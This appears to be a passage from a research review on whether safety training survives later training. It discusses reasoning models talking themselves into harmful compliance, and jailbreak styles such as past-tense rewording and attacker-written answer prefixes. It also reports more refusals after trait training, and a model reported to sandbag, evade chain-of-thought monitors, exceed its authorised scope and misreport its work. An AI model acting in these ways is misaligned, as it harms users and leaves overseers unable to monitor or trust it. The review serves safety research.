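The nine models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They include two of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models and three sizes of s1.1, a Qwen model trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Each model received the 313 StrongREJECT requests without a jailbreak, and a separate model scored the answers from 1 (no help) to 5. Yong and Bach counted any score above 1 as harmful. By that measure, fewer than 5% of the chat models' answers were harmful, compared with 60% to 95% of the reasoning models' answers.

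The measure is strict, since even vague guidance scores a 2. The researchers also fixed the reasoning length at 500 tokens, which may have stopped some models before they reconsidered. Neither choice seems likely to explain a gap this large.

In *self-jailbreaking*, a model reasons its way out of refusing a harmful request, without any trick from the user. It may assume that the user has a harmless purpose, that the question is hypothetical, or that the answer could do some good. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already reasoned correctly that the request was harmful. Three of the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when asked directly whether the requests were safe.

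The models could therefore still identify what is harmful, but they no longer acted on it. The explanation proposed for the small students' failures, that they reverted to the original model, can't account for this because the original models refused. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the new training data, so s1.1 did not copy its excuses from there either.

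Self-jailbreaking is only part of the problem. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained such an excuse, so in many of the others the model complied without offering one.

It is also unclear which kinds of training cause the problem. The study lists two of the nine models as trained by reinforcement learning alone, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from an R1-Distill model that could already reason. The study compares Nemotron with an earlier chat model, so the damage may have happened before Nvidia's training.

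### What an excuse changes inside the model

To study the mechanism, Yong and Bach looked for directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to complying with a request and to perceiving it as harmful. They gave s1.1-7B's original chat model opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to refuse, and compared its average internal vectors under the two. The score at layer $l$ is

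$$\frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where $h_l$ is the internal vector at the end of a sentence, $v_l$ is the direction for that layer, and $\lVert V \rVert$ is the length of all the layers' directions joined into one vector.

s1.1-7B already scored much higher on compliance than the chat model before it had written any reasoning. In 102 hand-labeled cases, the self-jailbreaking sentence, where the model gives its excuse, raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 ± 0.8 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 ± 0.4. The researchers also had the model rewrite that sentence to remove the excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 ± 0.7 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1 ± 0.5.

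In another experiment, the researchers added the harmfulness direction back to the model's vectors just after the excuse. Without this change, about 90% of the answers were accurate outlines with some specific details. The more strongly they added the direction, the more often the model refused.

Together these results are good evidence that the excuses matter. The study doesn't report the share of harmful answers after the sentence was rewritten, which would be the most direct evidence; it reports only the internal scores for that experiment. Adding the harmfulness direction is a less specific test, because a model made to represent every request as harmful might refuse harmless ones too. Yong and Bach also cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models become substantially safer when forced to answer without thinking, as one would expect if the reasoning causes some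 of the harmful answers.

### Fifty examples of reasoning about rules

OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better when it had more computation for reasoning. One difference between o1 and s1.1 is that OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about rules, whereas s1.1 had learned to reason only about technical problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach repeated s1.1-7B's training with 50 extra examples of recalling a usage policy and applying it to a harmful request, much as in deliberative alignment. They did the same with a Llama model. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

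| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 examples | Llama 8B | With 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Requests reworded in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The new s1.1-7B did as well as before on mathematics and science questions, and its compliance score was lower. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an attempt at self-jailbreaking, but the model refused anyway. The extra examples evidently did more to stop the model from acting on these attempts than to prevent them.

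Disguised requests remained a weakness, and more examples of the same kind would probably not help much. A Llama model trained on the full set of about 1,000 examples still gave harmful answers to 21.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Yong and Bach conclude that training needs to include adversarial requests as well as plain ones.

The 50 safety examples were in the same training run as the technical ones, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to reason about rules and mathematics together. It didn't test whether rules learned first would survive later mathematics training, which is the order in which the chat models lost their refusals. To test that, one would train a model on the safety examples, then on the technical ones, and compare it with a model that had learned to refuse without reasoning.

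The anti-scheming version of o4-mini went through training in that order and kept most of what it had learned, perhaps because it had learned to apply its rules within a chain of thought and the programming training continued to use one. The chat models, by contrast, had learned to refuse immediately, and reasoning put hundreds of tokens between the request and the answer. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in model size, the behaviour measured and the later training.

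### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Two other lines of work from 2026 train models to behave well without copying a deliberating teacher. One trains models on documents about AIs that behave well, and the other rewards good behaviour directly. Their results can show whether a tendency learned in one stage of training lasts through the next and whether it extends to unfamiliar tasks, but not how long a model retains a written specification or the habit of reasoning about it.

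Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They did this mostly by adding synthetic news articles, stories, research papers and similar texts, which made up about 1% of the training data. An AI in a high-stakes situation chooses the aligned action in one set of these texts and the misaligned action in the other. The models then answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in most of the questions, but none for 1,503 held-out questions.

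| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions are the more convincing test because a model could do well on the others by repeating choices it had read about. The aligned documents helped equally on both sets, while the misaligned documents had little effect on the first set and none on the second.

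Part of the benefit remained after later training. After both models were trained on conversations and on people's or models' preferences between answers, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of the benefit also remained when the researchers added the documents only in *midtraining*, a final stage of training on text before a model learns to act as an assistant.

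This was an easy test of persistence, because the later training included its own safety examples and did not reward misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and their models were too weak for realistic agent work.

### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) filled both gaps. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. They left out safety training, which might have obscured the documents' effect.

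On the questions from the earlier study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, with the model trained on documents about aligned AIs doing best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs doing worst. The differences were smaller than before, and smaller still on the held-out questions. On seven tests of chat behaviour, neither set of documents was consistently better. The model trained on the misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the aligned documents helped in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone.

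The agent tests included programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating and a selection of Apollo's scheming tests. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly. A small effect on familiar questions remained after reasoning training, but no significant effect appeared in realistic agent work.

This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning erased a broader effect, because stories about fictional AIs may never have influenced how the model behaves as an agent. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that other material might work better, such as a model's specification or demonstrations of reasoning about it. Using that material would make midtraining more like deliberative alignment.

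On several chat tests, the model was better aligned after training on either set of documents than after training on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on either set makes alignment more salient to the model. It also suggests that the documents may make models more aware of being tested, in which case the higher scores would be weaker evidence of alignment.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

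Rewarding good behaviour in a small part of training had much broader effects in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote training conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

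The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, but by an average of only 3.6 points. As with the anti-scheming models, the improvement seems smaller on realistic inputs.

In a stricter test of transfer, the researchers limited the 5% to conversations about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In another control, they kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. They found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so seeing the conversations was not enough without the original reward.

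Some of the improvement comes from refusing more. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on a suite of 20 alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only responses where neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of the 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a 0-to-1 scale. But seven of the tests measure traits it was trained on. The average gain is about 0.06 on the other 13 and only 0.002 on the anti-scheming tests. Most of the progress against scheming thus seems to come from refusing, although refusing can be the right response when a model can't finish a task honestly.

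The paper also tests both models with a prompt telling them to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A helpful version of the prompt improved both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

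| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions from clinicians' chats | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned the bad medical advice nearly as well as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. This is the paper's most relevant experiment on whether learned behaviour survives later training, but it has the weakest control. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

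Their model did not become harder to monitor. On all three tests they ran, another model's ability to tell bad behaviour from good by reading the chain of thought held steady or improved.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview of September 3, 2026, OpenAI says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking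 text.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, some of that drop could be because Astra's is harder to monitor, but OpenAI also reports improvements on other alignment tests.

The safety overview does not attribute the decrease to a loss of earlier safety training. Outside experts have focused on Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation without writing anything down. But Fortune (2026) reports that they mainly feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not necessarily that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

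On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said it also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

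Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI has not yet established what caused the regression, so it is too early to count it as a case of later training weakening a learned rule.
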